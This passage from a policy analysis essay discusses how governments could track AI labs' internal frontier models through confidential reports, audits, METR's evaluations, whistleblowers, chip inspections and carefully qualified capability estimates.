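Confidential reporting is the easiest form of access to arrange, and California already has a channel for the risk summaries that SB 53 requires, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that weakened the bill by removing the public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is what Anthropic spends on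 computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if use of those models changes significantly. A short public version would omit sensitive details, which regulators or trusted evaluators would receive privately. The reports would include how internal models differ from public ones, how long the internal models work without human direction, and what share of internal inference runs on them.

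Only two of the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would prioritize help much with estimating a lab's lead or pace: how far internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The other two concern safety measures and the monitoring of bad behavior. The share of computing power is not among the four, although Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report its distribution to governments confidentially. They suggest that governments might combine these reports into industry-wide totals, which would protect each lab's secrets but also hide which lab was moving fastest.

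Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer labs access to energy and help with security in exchange for transparency. This might produce more reports, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them.

Auditors can check some of what a company reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

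In the broadest exercise so far, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview during that period, so an assessor with such access could have learned of the model weeks before the leak in late March.

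The terms let any company withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its private information, so a lab with alarming results could have dropped out of the report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider important to its assessment. Readers therefore can't use the report to rank the four labs.

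Whistleblowers can reveal a project that nobody knew to audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects them to be useful because people working on a secret project may themselves fear the result. If each of n people independently has a chance p of speaking out, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

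If each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 39% with 500 people but only 5% with 50. Research automation could therefore weaken human sources just as they become most valuable, because a lab would need fewer people who know what its agents are doing. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that human sources will become more important as AI fills other channels with disinformation and noise.

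Inspectors could see what satellites can't, including the type of chip and, with a sensor on its power supply, whether it is training a model. But they have to know where to go. The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with most of the leads expected to come from national intelligence agencies. Its monitoring would cover clusters as small as 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the sites that satellites reliably find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding records from suppliers of specialized equipment, but concludes that even inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security.

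A government would mainly learn from inspections where chips are and what they are being used for. It would learn more about a hidden model's capability from an auditor who can test the model.

### Reporting a range to a government

An estimate can mislead when it is quoted without its assumptions. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before an AI agreement took effect, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes that the diversion starts a year before the agreement, that both sides act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

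One commenter took the median, 1.5 million H100e, as the computing power of a working secret project, but a reply pointed out that the figure didn't yet allow for detection. The amount sounds negligible when given as 1%, but 1.5 million H100e is almost as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

An analyst can find the most important assumption by changing one input at a time. For example, an estimate of 182 on the ECI for Anthropic's internal frontier in early December 2026 is based on progress of 24 points a year and a four-month release lag. Raising the pace to 29 points a year adds less than 2 points to the estimate, but doubling the lag adds 8, so the release lag is the assumption the government most needs to hear about.

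The low end of the range is 174, the score of Fable 5.2, since Anthropic had launched that model only about four weeks earlier and might have had nothing better. The high end, with the faster pace and a four-month lag, is 184. The analyst could then write:

Anthropic's best internal model probably scores between 174 and 184, while its best public model scores 174. This estimate assumes that Anthropic still releases its strongest models within about four months. If it now keeps them for internal use, the score could be well above 184. The estimate expires on March 5, 2027, or earlier if Anthropic releases or discloses a stronger model.

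The expiry date follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold.

The analyst should also say how likely the assumption is to be true. Suppose the range has an 80% chance of being right if Anthropic's release practice hasn't changed, and the analyst is 75% sure that it hasn't. The range could then have as little as a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance of being right, and an official who heard only the 80% could be too confident.
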